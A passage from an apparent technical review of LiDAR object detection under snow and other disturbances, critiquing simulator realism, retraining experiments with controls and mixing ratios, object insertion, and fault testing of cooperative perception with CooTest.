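The original FRD is also unstable because it uses a random sample of 4,096 feature values, according to *Towards Realistic Scene Generation with LiDAR Diffusion Models* (2024), which averages the features instead. FRD is still in use. *CrossLiDAR* (2026) calculates it for scans from Waymo's four side sensors, using a downloaded network. It would be worth checking first whether such a network can segment real scans from the sensor in question.

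Simpler statistics have similar limits. Anand and colleagues evaluated the return strengths that PICWGAN assigns by comparing their distribution with the real one using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.27 for snow, compared with 10.48 for a purely physical simulation, but the two figures come from different tasks. PICWGAN learned from real CADC scans and reproduced return strengths in other CADC scans, while the figure for the physical simulation compares artificial streets with CADC. A detector trained on PICWGAN's version of those artificial streets reached only 6 AP on real snowy cars, against 45 for one trained on real snowy scans. Because the streets and cars were artificial as well as the snow, the low score doesn't show that the return strengths were wrong, but it does show that a good match on one property doesn't guarantee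 a useful scan.

### Comparing a detector's errors

To check whether simulated snow is realistic for detection, a tester can run the same detector on simulated and real snow, but must compare the kinds of error as well as average precision (AP). On WADS-3D, for instance, Yang and Bos found that false detections in real snow were mostly boxes on empty background and less often badly placed boxes around real cars. Simulated snow that mainly caused the detector to misplace boxes around cars would therefore be unrealistic, even if it produced the same AP as real snow.

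A related question is whether a detector that does well on simulated damage also does well in real weather. For camera images, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares many segmentation models' scores on synthetic corruptions with their scores on ACDC, a set of real images taken in difficult conditions, and finds that average performance on the two correlates strongly. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), also testing camera segmentation, finds that scores on synthetic snow correlate strongly with scores on ACDC, but scores on synthetic fog only weakly.

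A strong correlation between synthetic and real scores makes a synthetic test useful for ranking models, but not for predicting how far their scores will drop. If every model scored 20 points lower on synthetic snow than on real snow, the correlation would be perfect, but every prediction would be 20 points too low. Some of the correlation may also arise because better models tend to score higher on any test.

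LiDAR research does not seem to have an equivalent study, yet researchers often use synthetic benchmarks as a substitute for real conditions. For example, *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* presents its results on the simulated test sets by Kong and colleagues as evidence of robustness to real-world corruptions. This may be justified, but results for cameras only weakly support it, because fog affects a photograph very differently from a LiDAR scan.

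### Recording the same roads with and without snow

Ideally, a tester would have two real scans of the same street with the same cars in the same places, one in clear weather and one in snow. A snow simulator would have to reproduce the difference between them. Nobody can arrange this in traffic, but *How Hard is Snow?* (Tang, Sedwards and colleagues, 2025) came fairly close with CADC+.

To pair each snowy CADC drive with a clear-weather one, the researchers searched more than 400 clear-weather recordings that the same vehicle had made around Waterloo in the same period. They looked for a drive on the same road, preferably in the same direction and lane, with at least as many other road users. They found good matches for 53 of the 74 snowy drives. For 15 others they chose a similar place, such as a different car park, and for the last six they matched only the kind of traffic.

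They then trained the voxel detector VoxelNeXt on different versions of the data, including real clear scans, real snowy scans, and snowy scans from which a program had removed the snow points. The table gives AP for cars at the easier of Waymo's two difficulty levels.

| Training data | Tested on real snow | Tested in real clear weather |
|---|---|---|
| Real clear scans | 64.2 | 73.5 |
| Snow removed by DROR, a statistical filter | 63.0 | 66.8 |
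| Snow removed by LiSnowNet, a neural network | 64.9 | 68.8 |
| Real snowy scans | 67.4 | 69.2 |

The detector trained on clear scans scored 9.3 points lower in snow than in clear weather, while the one trained on snowy scans scored 1.8 points lower. Tang and colleagues conclude that snow makes scans look unfamiliar, which training can correct, but also destroys information that training can't restore. The evidence for the lost information is weaker. The 1.8-point gap is small enough to come partly from the drives without a close match, although it was similar (2.3 points) when they also trained on automatically labelled scans.

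The two middle rows test whether removing snow from a scan produces a realistic clear one. Tang and colleagues judge the simulated clear scans unrealistic because, in clear weather, the detector trained on LiSnowNet's output scored nearly 5 points lower than the one trained on real clear scans, and about the same as the one trained on snow. On real snow, the detectors trained on simulated and real clear scans scored almost the same, so testing only on snow could have led to the opposite conclusion.

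Even on the same road, paired snowy and clear scans differ in more than the weather. People drive more slowly in snow, and CADC contains more parked cars than its clear counterpart. Other datasets are not paired at all, and the snowfall in STF is lighter than in CADC. *Release of Snowy Scenes* (Aksoy, 2026) announces a dataset of more than 5,000 labelled scans from Finland, all recorded in snow.

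### Higher scores in heavier snow

Most simulation studies predict that detection gets steadily worse as snowfall increases, but Yang and Bos found the reverse in two sets of real recordings, WADS-3D and CADC. They counted the snow points in each scan with two filters, one for isolated points and one for weak returns. Snow made up 0.7 to 28 per cent of the points in WADS-3D scans and 0.7 to 21 per cent in CADC scans. They then sorted the scans by the number of snow points into groups with about the same number of cars in each.

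The five detectors tested on WADS-3D had been trained only on KITTI's clear scans. CADC's sensor has half as many beams as KITTI's, so the detectors were first trained further on half of CADC with the snow points removed, then tested on the other half with the snow left in. The AP of all five detectors rose with snowfall on WADS-3D. It also rose overall on CADC, though less steadily. Most of the gain came from finding more of the cars. The number of false detections varied without a clear trend.

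Yang and Bos removed the snow points and ran the detectors again to find out whether the falling snow itself was responsible. AP rose by an average of 6.72 per cent on WADS-3D and hardly changed on CADC. They do not state whether the 6.72 per cent is a relative change or a difference in AP points. The snow in the air was therefore lowering AP somewhat on WADS-3D, as the simulators predict. But AP still increased with snowfall in both datasets without the snow points, so something else must have made the cars in heavy snow easier to detect.

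The 6.72 per cent probably understates the harm. *3D Roadway Scene Object Detection with LiDARs in Snowfall Conditions* (2025) points out that filters of this kind can't compensate for laser light weakened by snow, and that filters based on point density become less accurate in dense snow. Removing a false point also doesn't restore the car point it replaced.

The number of points on each car rose with snowfall (r = 0.82 on WADS-3D and 0.73 on CADC). On CADC, the cars' average return strength rose too (r = 0.69). These correlations are high partly because Yang and Bos calculated them from group averages, which smooth out the variation between individual cars. The reported p-values imply ten groups on WADS-3D and fifteen on CADC. The association between point count and snowfall is still statistically significant in both datasets, and it fits the finding that point count is the best predictor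 of whether a detector finds a car.

### Is snow on the cars the cause?

Yang and Bos propose three explanations. Snow may smooth the background, covering bushes and kerbs so that cars stand out more. Flakes close to a car may end up inside its bounding box and add to its point count. Snow lying on a car may also make it return more light, because clean paint partly acts as a mirror and deflects slanting pulses away from the sensor, while snow scatters them in all directions.

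The first explanation doesn't account for the extra points. The trend persisted after filtering to remove the flakes, which is evidence against the second, although a filter that looks for isolated points may well miss flakes right next to the bodywork. Yang and Bos favour snow on the cars as the explanation, which also adds volume.

*Geometric and Radiometric Enhancements of Vehicles in LiDAR Point Clouds* (2026) provides some direct evidence that snow cover changes how vehicles appear in scans. In a controlled experiment with four different LiDARs, snow-covered vehicles were larger than clean ones and produced more points and stronger returns, especially at long range and at steep angles. This effect could explain the trend on the road only if the cars in the heavy-snow scans had more snow on them than the others, which the experiment can't show. Heavy snowfall and thick cover often occur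 together, but a car that has just left a garage can be clean in heavy snow, and a parked car can stay covered long after the snow stops.

According to *LIORNet* (2026), the original WADS recordings have separate labels for falling and accumulated snow. If the accumulated-snow label includes snow on vehicles, researchers could test directly whether such snow becomes more common as snowfall increases.

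CADC+ offers some evidence against the proposed cause. If snow cover added many points, snow-covered cars should have more points, but Tang and colleagues found almost the same number per labelled object in snowy and clear weather. This evidence is not decisive, because falling snow may have removed about as many points as the cover added, and a difference of 10 or 20 per cent would be hard to see on their graph's logarithmic scale.

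### Why other studies find losses

*Understanding LiDAR Performance for Autonomous Vehicles Under Snowfall Conditions*, a 2024 paper by C. Sun, P. Sun and others, reports that vehicle detection fell by up to 50 per cent in heavy snow. Yang and Bos object that it combines scans from four datasets, Boreas, CADC, WADS and RADIATE, all recorded with different sensors. Boreas used 128 beams and CADC 32, so the same car gets far fewer points in CADC. If most of the heavy-snow scans come from sensors with fewer beams, detection will appear to get worse with snowfall even if the snow has no effect.

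Sensors can also respond differently to the same snow. TechWorks' *The Effect of Snow on LiDAR Performance* (2026) describes tests in which snowfall shortened the detectable range and weakened the returns. The effect appeared to be larger for 1550 nm LiDARs than for 905 nm ones.

The CADC+ results don't have this problem because all the scans come from one vehicle. They are also consistent with the results of Yang and Bos, who compared heavy snow with light snow and had no clear scans from the same roads. A detector could lose 9 points between clear weather and light snow, then recover some of them as the snow gets heavier.

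Traffic can produce such a recovery even if snow makes every single car harder to find. Take the following invented figures for recall, the share of cars found:

| | Cars with few points | Cars with many points | All cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 40% found (half of the cars) | 90% found (half of the cars) | 65% found |
| Heavy snow | 35% found (a fifth of the cars) | 85% found (four fifths of the cars) | 75% found |

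Heavy snow lowers recall by 5 percentage points both for cars with many LiDAR points and for cars with few, but overall recall rises by 10 points because a larger share of the cars have many. With the same mix of cars as in light snow, recall in heavy snow would be 60 per cent, 5 points lower than in light snow. The mix could easily change in this way in CADC. Pitropov and colleagues recorded it on three days with varying traffic, so the heaviest snow may coincide with a particular street or a row of parked cars.

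Distance could have the same effect, since cars 10 per cent closer get about 23 per cent more points. Yang and Bos found no significant correlation between snowfall and distance in WADS-3D (r = −0.28). But with only ten groups, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.4, so cars may well have been closer in heavier snow. They don't report this correlation for CADC.

The labels may add to the effect, because annotators can only draw boxes around cars they can see. If heavy snow hides a distant car from both the annotator and the detector, the car gets no label and does not count as a miss. The remaining labeled cars are closer and have more points, which would raise both the average point count and AP.

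A tester can correct for all this by comparing cars with similar distances and point counts, but whether to do so depends on what caused the extra points. If they come from traffic or missing labels, they are unrelated to how well a detector works in snow, and the correction is needed. If they come from snow on the cars, they are a real effect of winter on the scan, and correcting for them would remove a real benefit.

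### What this means for snow simulators

The snowfall program by Hahner and colleagues, like others that add flakes to recorded scans, keeps the cars, their distances and the sensor fixed, which isolates the effect of airborne snow. Its results may differ from a detector's performance on a real winter day, when snow also lies on the cars and the traffic is different. Suppose airborne snow lowers a detector's AP by 7 points and snow on the cars raises it by 10. AP on the road would rise by 3 points, but even a perfect simulation of the falling snow would predict a 7-point drop.

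The evidence for such a reversal comes from comparing heavier snow with lighter snow. The matched recordings still show a loss from clear weather to snow, so a developer preparing for a first winter can expect one. The size of that loss is much less certain. On CADC+, it ranged from 1.8 to 9.3 points for the same type of detector, depending on the training data.

CADC+ could also be used to test a snow simulator directly, by adding simulated snow to the clear scans and running the detector trained on real clear scans. If the simulated snow is realistic, the detector's AP should fall from 73.5 to about 64, and it should miss the same kinds of cars as it does in real snow. Matching the AP alone would not be enough. If snow on the cars really does help detection, a simulator that leaves it out could match the AP only by adding too little snow to the air. Tang and colleagues left this test for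 later because the existing simulators did not directly support their sensor and would have needed careful adjustment.

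## Does retraining repair the failures that the tests found?

After finding failures with an operator, a developer usually applies the same operator to the training scans, retrains the detector on a mixture of altered and unaltered scans, and tests it on other altered scans. AP on these test scans usually rises. *MetaLiDAR*, one of the metamorphic testing tools described earlier, reports in its abstract that retraining significantly improved the robustness of detectors, but the abstract gives no figure. Even a large rise would be hard to interpret, because it can have several causes, some of which do not improve detection on the road.

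### What a gain can mean

The detector may have learned to cope with the disturbance, for instance by learning that a few stray points in front of a car do not change the car's shape. The developer wants this, and the improvement should carry over to any realistic version of the same disturbance.

A retrained detector may have learned the artifacts of one simulator. For example, the rain program by Kilic and colleagues deletes all points with a recorded return strength of zero, even in light rain. A detector retrained on its output would get better at recognising cars without those points, and its AP on other scans from the same program would rise. But real drizzle does not delete those points, so the retraining would help little in real light rain.

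Extra data and training time can also raise AP. Adding one altered copy of every scan doubles the number of scans the detector processes in each pass through the training data. *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors...* (Eskandar, 2024) found that training on more clear-weather data improved robustness to bad weather more than training on bad-weather data did.

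An untransformed control separates this last cause from the others. The control gets the same extra training on the same seed scans, but without the alteration. On the altered test scans,

AP(retrained) − AP(original) = [AP(control) − AP(original)] + [AP(retrained) − AP(control)].

The control's gain over the original detector is the effect of more training, and the retrained detector's gain over the control is the effect of the alteration. If the original detector scores 60, the control 63 and the retrained detector 66, the alteration accounts for 3 of the 6 points gained. The control can't show whether those 3 points come from the disturbance or from the simulator's traces. To find out, the tester needs real scans or scans from a different program that simulates the same disturbance. For example, a detector retrained with one of the two snow programs described earlier could be tested with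 the other.

### Five conditions for a telling result

1. *The test scans come from separate drives.* Successive scans from one drive show nearly the same scene. If a developer splits the scans at random, the same parked cars appear in training and in testing, and the detector can score well by remembering them.
2. *The test includes perturbations and severities that the training did not.* Otherwise the result applies only to disturbances that the developer had thought of and could simulate.
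3. *There is an untransformed control.*
4. *The developer trains each version several times.* Training involves random choices, so scores vary from run to run. If they typically vary by 0.7 AP points, the difference between two single runs varies by 0.7 × √2, or about 1 AP point, and a gain of that size means little. With five runs of each version, the variation shrinks to about 0.4.
5. *The developer also tests on unaltered scans.* This reveals any loss in ordinary driving. It also shows whether the detector has become more robust or simply better at everything.

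### Training and testing on the same perturbations

*Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* gives recent figures for the usual experiment. The researchers made one altered copy of every training scan, using one of six perturbations (fewer points, extra points, Gaussian noise, background clutter, rain or snow) at severity 4 out of 5. They retrained two detectors on equal numbers of altered and unaltered scans, then tested them on scans with the same six perturbations at the same severity. The table gives AP for cars, at medium difficulty on KITTI and averaged over three distance ranges on ONCE, another driving dataset.

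| Dataset and detector | Unaltered scans, before → after | Altered scans, before → after | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, PointRCNN | 80.7 → 80.0 | 61.0 → 64.7 | 19% |
| KITTI, SECOND | 81.6 → 78.0 | 62.2 → 67.8 | 29% |
| ONCE, PointRCNN | 43.8 → 43.5 | 25.0 → 32.2 | 38% |
| ONCE, SECOND | 68.7 → 69.7 | 35.9 → 46.3 | 32% |

The last column shows the AP gained on altered scans as a fraction of the AP originally lost to the perturbations. Retraining helped in all four cases, but it recovered less than two fifths of the loss, even though it used exactly these perturbations.

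Missing LiDAR points probably explain part of the remaining loss. On ONCE, retraining raised PointRCNN's AP on altered scans by 15.0 points for cars within 30 m, 6.5 between 30 and 50 m, and only 0.1 beyond 50 m. SECOND's AP rose by 17.0, 9.8 and 4.4 points over the same ranges. A distant car has few LiDAR points, and retraining cannot restore those that a perturbation has deleted.

The study has no control in which the detectors were retrained on untransformed scans. The "before" scores come from the published detectors, so some of the gain may come from extra training. That share is probably small. If extra training had made the detectors much better in general, their AP on unaltered scans should also have risen, but it fell in three of the four cases and rose by only 1 point in the other.

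Small differences in these results are not reliable. The researchers averaged over several training runs but did not report the spread. They list full-size PointRCNN on KITTI twice, once as the retrained detector in the table above and once as a baseline trained on the same mixture in random order. The two setups appear to be the same, but AP on the hardest altered cars is 60.1 in one and 62.0 in the other. A gain of 1 or 2 points on these cars could therefore be chance.

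### Gains that also appear on unaltered scans

The same study tested whether the order of the training scans matters. For each pair of altered and unaltered scans, seven existing detectors produced a combined set of boxes for both versions, and a program calculated how far the two sets differed:

u = average change in confidence + average of (1 − IoU) + 0.5 × share of unmatched boxes.

The first two terms cover only boxes that match between the two versions, and IoU is measured from above. The researchers then presented the scans to the detector in order of increasing u in every pass, so the most strongly affected scans came last.

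Compared with random order, the new order raised PointRCNN's AP on altered KITTI scans from 64.9 to 67.1, a gain more than half the size of the whole gain from retraining. But AP on unaltered scans rose about as much, from 79.6 to 82.1, so the new order improved the detector in general, with no extra benefit on altered scans.

Kong and colleagues obtained a similar result in segmentation. They trained a network on scans that combined regions from different recordings. These scans had impossible street layouts but none of the eight perturbations in their benchmark. The network's accuracy on unaltered scans, measured by the overlap between predicted and true classes, rose from 62.8 to 69.2. The share of this accuracy that it kept on altered scans rose from 81.9 to 84.7 per cent. Multiplying the two shows that accuracy on altered scans rose from about 51.4 to 58.6. This gain of 7.2 points is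 only slightly larger than the 6.4-point gain on unaltered scans, so nearly all of the apparent gain in robustness came with a general improvement in accuracy.

In *Enhancing Robustness of LiDAR-Based Perception in Adverse Weather using Point Cloud Augmentations* (2023), Teufel, Gamerdinger and colleagues provide the best comparison with simple alternatives, and they tested on real weather. In each training run, they trained the detector Voxel R-CNN from scratch for 80 passes over half of STF's 6,306 clear scans, using one kind of alteration. The table gives AP for cars of medium difficulty.

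| Alteration during training | Clear | Dense fog | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 11.4 | 20.0 | 17.7 |
| The detector's standard set | 32.3 | 16.9 | 28.3 | 23.9 |
| Shifting the whole scan | 34.3 | 17.6 | 31.6 | 28.8 |
| Deleting random points | 28.7 | 13.7 | 26.3 | 20.0 |
| Simulated fog | 32.1 | 20.9 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Simulated snow | 28.6 | 16.2 | 26.6 | 25.8 |
| Simulated rain | 24.3 | 9.4 | 21.2 | 14.6 |

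Compared with the first row, the snow simulator raised AP by 6.6 points in real snow, but it also raised AP by 5.8 points in clear weather, so the improvement in snow may not come mainly from simulating snow. Shifting every point and box in a scan by the same random amount, typically a metre or two along each axis, raised AP in snow by 11.6 points without simulating any weather. The gains reported in the abstract, 3.35 AP points in snow and 4.87 in rain over the standard set, both come from these shifts.

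The exception is dense fog, where the fog simulator beat shifting by 3.3 points. Shifting did better in clear weather, so the detector must have learned something specific to fog from the simulator. The simulator also had an advantage because its developers had fitted its settings to real foggy scans.

All these scores are somewhat too high because Teufel and colleagues chose settings and reported scores using the same scans. For each alteration, they tried many settings and kept the run that scored best on the light-fog scans or, for the weather simulators, on scans of the corresponding weather. The ranking is probably more reliable than the scores, but it may favor alterations with fewer settings. The snow simulator has four settings to tune and shifting has one, so the search may have come closer to the best result for shifting.

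### Pasting objects into training scans

Long before most of the test tools existed, developers routinely used a kind of synthetic training data called ground-truth sampling, which pastes in labelled objects from other scans. *Advancements in Point Cloud Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* (Zhu, Fan and Weng, 2023) traces the method to the detector SECOND, which pasted in randomly chosen objects and then removed those that collided with existing ones. Many versions still place cars among trees or inside walls and omit their shadows.

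*LiDAR-Aug* (Fang, Zuo and colleagues, 2021) replaces the copied objects with digital models that block the laser beams behind them. It divides the ground into 1 m by 1 m squares and accepts a square if its points differ in height by less than 10 cm and lie within 10 cm of the fitted road surface. It places cars and pedestrians on accepted squares, then checks for overlaps and recalculates the blocked beams much as the insertion tools for testing do.

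These experiments test detectors on real, unaltered KITTI scans, so a detector cannot score higher by recognising a simulator's traces in the test data. The table gives AP at medium difficulty.

| Detector | Cars: no insertion / copied / rendered | Pedestrians: no insertion / copied / rendered |
|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 76.1 / 76.5 / 77.0 | 46.5 / 53.0 / 54.6 |
| PointPillars | 73.6 / 77.0 / 77.8 | 43.8 / 52.3 / 55.2 |
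| PointRCNN | 77.7 / 78.6 / 79.5 | 55.0 / 58.0 / 59.1 |
| PV-RCNN | 78.8 / 83.9 / 84.2 | 53.8 / 54.8 / 58.9 |

Copied objects raised AP by an average of 2.4 points for cars and 4.8 for pedestrians. Rendering them with correct shadows added another 0.6 points for cars and 2.4 for pedestrians. (Fang and colleagues give the last figure as 3.19, apparently because they divided the total for four detectors by three.) Pedestrian detection may improve more because KITTI contains far fewer pedestrians than cars.

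Synthetic cars helped when added to real ones but not when they replaced them. When Fang and colleagues replaced every real car in the training scans with a rendered one in the same position, PointRCNN's AP fell from 77.7 to 69.4. Moving the real cars to computer-chosen positions barely changed AP (77.2), so the drop came from the rendered cars' points rather than from the program's placement of cars.

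Inserting objects carelessly can make a detector worse than inserting none. PointRCNN scored 65.9 when trained with rendered cars in random places, almost 12 points below the version trained without inserted objects. Placement mattered much less for copied objects, with AP between 78.1 and 78.6 for every placement method. Fang and colleagues suggest that this is because copied cars keep their original points and only replace whatever was in the box, whereas a rendered car also changes the background.

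Adding carefully rendered objects to scans improves a detector little more than rotating, flipping or rescaling the whole scan. In tests by Fang and colleagues, PointRCNN scored 75.6 with neither method, 77.7 with the whole-scan changes alone and 77.8 with rendered objects alone. It scored 79.5 with both, so a developer has good reason to combine them. But these tests used only ordinary KITTI traffic, so they do not show whether a detector retrained this way makes fewer errors in the crowded scenes that insertion tests are designed to find.

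### Transfer from one perturbation to another

Developers cannot simulate every disturbance, so the value of retraining depends on how much training on one disturbance also helps with others. Early results for photographs were discouraging. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) found that image classifiers trained on one type of distortion could outperform people on that type but did very badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not even help with another kind of random pixel noise. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) later found that altering training images worked best when the alterations resembled the test corruptions. Several popular methods did worse on a new test set that they built from dissimilar corruptions.

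To measure transfer for a LiDAR detector, a tester can retrain it separately on each perturbation i, test every version on each perturbation j, and fill in a table with

Gᵢⱼ = AP(trained on i, tested on j) − AP(control, tested on j).

If the detector has learned only individual perturbations, the gains will lie on the diagonal, where the training perturbation i and the test perturbation j are the same. Gains off the diagonal show transfer to other perturbations. Closely related operators should count as one type, because training on random deletion and testing on deleted rows tests little that is new.

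*Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* contains a table of this kind, with noise types used in pretraining along one side and test corruptions along the other. But the table measures how accurately a network reconstructs its input, and better reconstruction does not necessarily mean more accurate bounding boxes. The October 2026 retraining experiment described above used all six perturbations in both training and testing, so it reports only an overall gain and cannot show transfer. The evidence for detection therefore has to come from studies that trained on general alterations and tested on something else.

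Li and colleagues trained their eight detectors with part-aware augmentation, which, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, cuts each object into four or eight blocks and alters the points in each block. They then tested on their 25 perturbations. The average loss for cars barely changed, from 11.01 to 10.85 AP points, and three of the eight detectors did not become more robust at all. The small gains were mostly in perturbations that also act on the points of individual objects:

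| Perturbation | AP points lost before | AP points lost after |
|---|---|---|
| Extra points clustered on objects | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| Uniform noise on objects | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| Gaussian noise on objects | 12.4 | 11.5 |
| Fog | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Snow | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| Rain | 26.5 | 27.5 |

Altering objects block by block did not help with weather, which changes the whole scan. Li and colleagues also tried cleaning the test scans with a filter that removes isolated points. The filter reduced the accuracy loss only for scattered background points and increased the average loss to 13.6 percentage points, probably because it also removed real points from cars.

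Kong and colleagues trained on a perturbation outside their benchmark, reasoning that the pattern of damage on the road is hard to predict. One copy of a network processed the full scan, another processed a version with a random 40 or 60 per cent of its points removed, and the training penalised differences between their outputs. In segmentation, adding this step raised accuracy on altered scans by about 1 to 2 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered scans by 0.1 or 0.2. The gain is small but, unlike the gain from combining scans, it is specific to altered scans. In both segmentation and detection, they saw clear improvements for missing beams, incomplete echoes and sensors with fewer lasers, all of which remove points, as the training did.

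The results of Teufel and colleagues partly contradict this pattern. In real snow, training on simulated fog worked better than training on simulated snow. In real rain, the detector trained on simulated snow scored 25.8, while the one trained on simulated rain scored only 14.6, which was lower than the score without altered training data. STF has just 118 scans in rain, so the rain scores are uncertain. Evidently, simulating the same type of weather does not reliably give the best transfer. A simulation of a different type may still move and delete points in a way that resembles the real disturbance, or may simply provide more varied training data.

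Some researchers therefore use broader alterations instead of simulating particular disturbances. Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues deform the objects in training scans by sliding their points along the laser beams, which keeps the number of points and the occlusions unchanged. They choose the deformations adversarially, to mislead the detector, and report better detection of objects with unfamiliar shapes. In segmentation, *Adaptive Augmentation-Aware Latent Learning for Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (2026) uses a wider range of perturbations than earlier methods. It also has to correct for semantic shift, in which strong alterations change what the points represent, so the original labels may no longer fit. *ResLPR* (2025) restores damaged scans before a vehicle uses them to recognise a place, partly on the grounds that training on corrupted data has limited effect when corruption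 types vary widely.

### Which conditions the experiments meet

None of the main experiments meets all five conditions. A dash in the table means that the paper's main results do not show whether the experiment meets that condition.

| Experiment | Separate drives | Unseen perturbations | Untransformed control | Repeated runs | Unaltered scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* | Yes | No | No | Averages without spread | Yes |
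| Li and colleagues | Yes | Mostly | – | – | – |
| Kong and colleagues (segmentation) | Yes | Mostly | Partly | – | Yes |
| Teufel and colleagues | Partly | Real weather, also used for tuning | Yes | Best run only | Yes |
| Fang and colleagues | Yes | No altered test scans | Yes | – | Yes |

The usual KITTI split of 3,712 training and 3,769 validation scans keeps each recorded sequence within one set, so experiments that use it meet the first condition. Teufel and colleagues divided STF's clear scans at random, which may have raised their clear-weather scores. "Mostly" in the second column means that the training alterations differ from the test perturbations but share some features, such as missing points. Kong and colleagues also report results for a version without the masking step, which provides a partial control.

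The lack of repeated runs matters most for Li and colleagues' result, an average improvement of only 0.16 AP points. It matters less for the results in the top row, where gains range from 3.7 to 10.4 points. The main weakness of those results is that they don't measure robustness to unfamiliar perturbations.

### Mixing ratios and losses on unaltered scans

Retraining can make a detector worse in ordinary conditions. SECOND, for example, lost 3.6 AP points on unaltered KITTI scans after retraining. Labeled boxes that contain no points may contribute to such losses because they encourage false detections. The training data in the October 2026 study could have included such boxes, since every altered scan kept its original boxes.

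Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the disturbances occur. If retraining gains G points on altered scans and costs L points on unaltered ones, the average AP improves only if the share of driving under such disturbances exceeds

L / (L + G).

The break-even share for SECOND on KITTI is 3.59 / (3.59 + 5.67), or 39 per cent of driving. For PointRCNN it is 15 per cent on KITTI and 4 per cent on ONCE. SECOND on ONCE improved on both kinds of scan, so it has no trade-off. Few cars spend 39 per cent of their time in conditions as bad as severity 4 out of 5. A developer might still accept the loss if errors in those conditions were much more dangerous, and could use the formula to work out how much more dangerous they would have to be.

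Retraining can work less well for pedestrians than for cars. The same study also trained a smaller, faster version of SECOND on the reordered mixture. Its AP for pedestrians on KITTI rose from 36.9 to 37.7 on altered scans but fell from 51.2 to 45.0 on unaltered ones, a loss that testing only on altered scans would have missed. At those rates, the new version would be the better choice only if more than 88 per cent of driving involved disturbances. The smaller network may account for much of the loss.

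A smaller share of altered scans might reduce the loss, but the study tested only equal numbers of altered and original scans. Teufel and colleagues varied the share, and their best settings for fog, rain and snow altered between 80 and 99 per cent of the training scans. AP in clear weather still rose, because their baseline was a detector trained without any alterations, which had much more room to improve than a fully developed one. They also drew a new severity for each altered scan, so the training data included mild as well as severe weather. The experiment with equal numbers instead used one altered copy of each scan, at a fixed, high severity. Severity can matter as much as the mixing ratio. For example, Kong and colleagues found that removing between 30 and 60 per cent of the points tended to give the most robust networks.

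## What happens when cooperating vehicles receive late, misplaced or damaged data?

If a parked van completely hides a pedestrian, retraining can't enable a detector to find that pedestrian in a single scan. In cooperative perception, a vehicle on the other side of the van, which may have a clear view, can share its data. This creates new ways to fail, because the data have to cross a radio link and each sender has to determine its own position precisely.

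### Sharing points, features or boxes

In *early fusion*, vehicles share raw points. The receiving car converts its partner's points to its own coordinates, adds them to its own scan and runs one detector on the result. This keeps all the detail but needs a fast link. A scan of 34,000 points, with four 4-byte numbers per point, takes up 544 kilobytes (KB), so sending ten scans a second requires about 44 megabits per second.

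In *intermediate fusion*, each vehicle runs the first part of the neural network and sends the resulting features, usually as a grid seen from above. The receiving car merges the features and calculates the boxes.

In *late fusion*, cars share only the bounding boxes their detectors output. The receiving car pools all the boxes and, where several overlap, keeps the one with the highest confidence score. Fifty boxes with eight numbers each take only 1.6 KB. But if two cars each record five points on a cyclist and neither detects the cyclist, late fusion cannot combine the ten points.

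*A Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes intermediate fusion as a compromise between accuracy and the amount of data sent. But *CooperScene* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) lists 10 megabytes (MB) of features per partner for the intermediate system V2VNet, about 18 times the size of the raw scan above. CoSDH, which sends only the features that the receiver needs, uses 59.5 KB.

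### Simulating delay, position errors and lost features

Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe *CooTest* as the first automated tool for testing cooperative perception. Its metamorphic relation is that the detected boxes should stay the same when the weather or the communication gets worse. It has four operators for communication faults and three for weather.

The *delay* operator replaces a partner's current data with data recorded up to 300 milliseconds (ms) earlier. Suppose a car 4.5 m long drives at 20 m/s. In 100 ms it moves 2 m, so a box based on the old data is 2 m too far back. If a box of length L is off by a distance d along the road, then

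IoU = (L − d) / (L + d) = (4.5 − 2) / (4.5 + 2) = 0.38.

This is below CooTest's threshold of 0.5. At this speed, the box fails once the delay exceeds 75 ms. At 5 m/s, it would pass with a delay of up to 300 ms, and a parked car's box would not be affected. The calculation assumes that the receiving car relies entirely on its partner's data. If its own LiDAR also detects the moving car, it gets two sets of points 2 m apart and has to select which set to use.

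The *position error* operator changes the matrix T that converts a partner's coordinates into the receiving car's:

p_receiver = T · p_partner.

CooTest shifts the partner's data by up to 20 cm along each axis and rotates it by up to 2 degrees. If the error is in the partner's heading, points move in proportion to their distance from the partner. A 2-degree rotation moves an object 10 m from the partner by 35 cm and one 50 m away by 1.7 m, almost the width of a car.

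Two more operators simulate *lost features*. One replaces randomly chosen parts of the feature grid with random noise, and the other does the same to whole channels (layers of the grid that each hold one feature). The share replaced can range from none to all. On a real link, the radio discards a packet that fails its error check, so the receiver knows which part is missing and can leave it blank or reuse older data. When the missing part is instead filled with random noise within the normal range of values, the network has no such indication that data is missing.

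To simulate weather, CooTest applies the rain, snow and fog programs by Kilic and colleagues to every vehicle's scan with the same settings. Delay and position error were already familiar problems before CooTest. *V2X-ViT* (2022) introduced a simulated dataset that includes both, along with a fusion system of the same name.

### Which faults lowered accuracy most

Guo and colleagues tested six systems on V2V4Real: one with early fusion, one with late fusion and four with intermediate fusion (V2VNet, V2X-ViT, AttFusion and F-Cooper).

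| Operator | Severity | Relative loss of AP |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility of 200 to 1,000 m | 22.3% |
| Snow | 0.1 to 2.4 mm/h | 21.7% |
| Rain | 0.1 to 10 mm/h | 20.6% |
| Random features lost | 0 to 100% | 20.3% |
| Whole channels lost | 0 to 100% | 16.0% |
| Delay | 0 to 300 ms | 8.3% |
| Position error | Up to 20 cm and 2 degrees | 1.8% |

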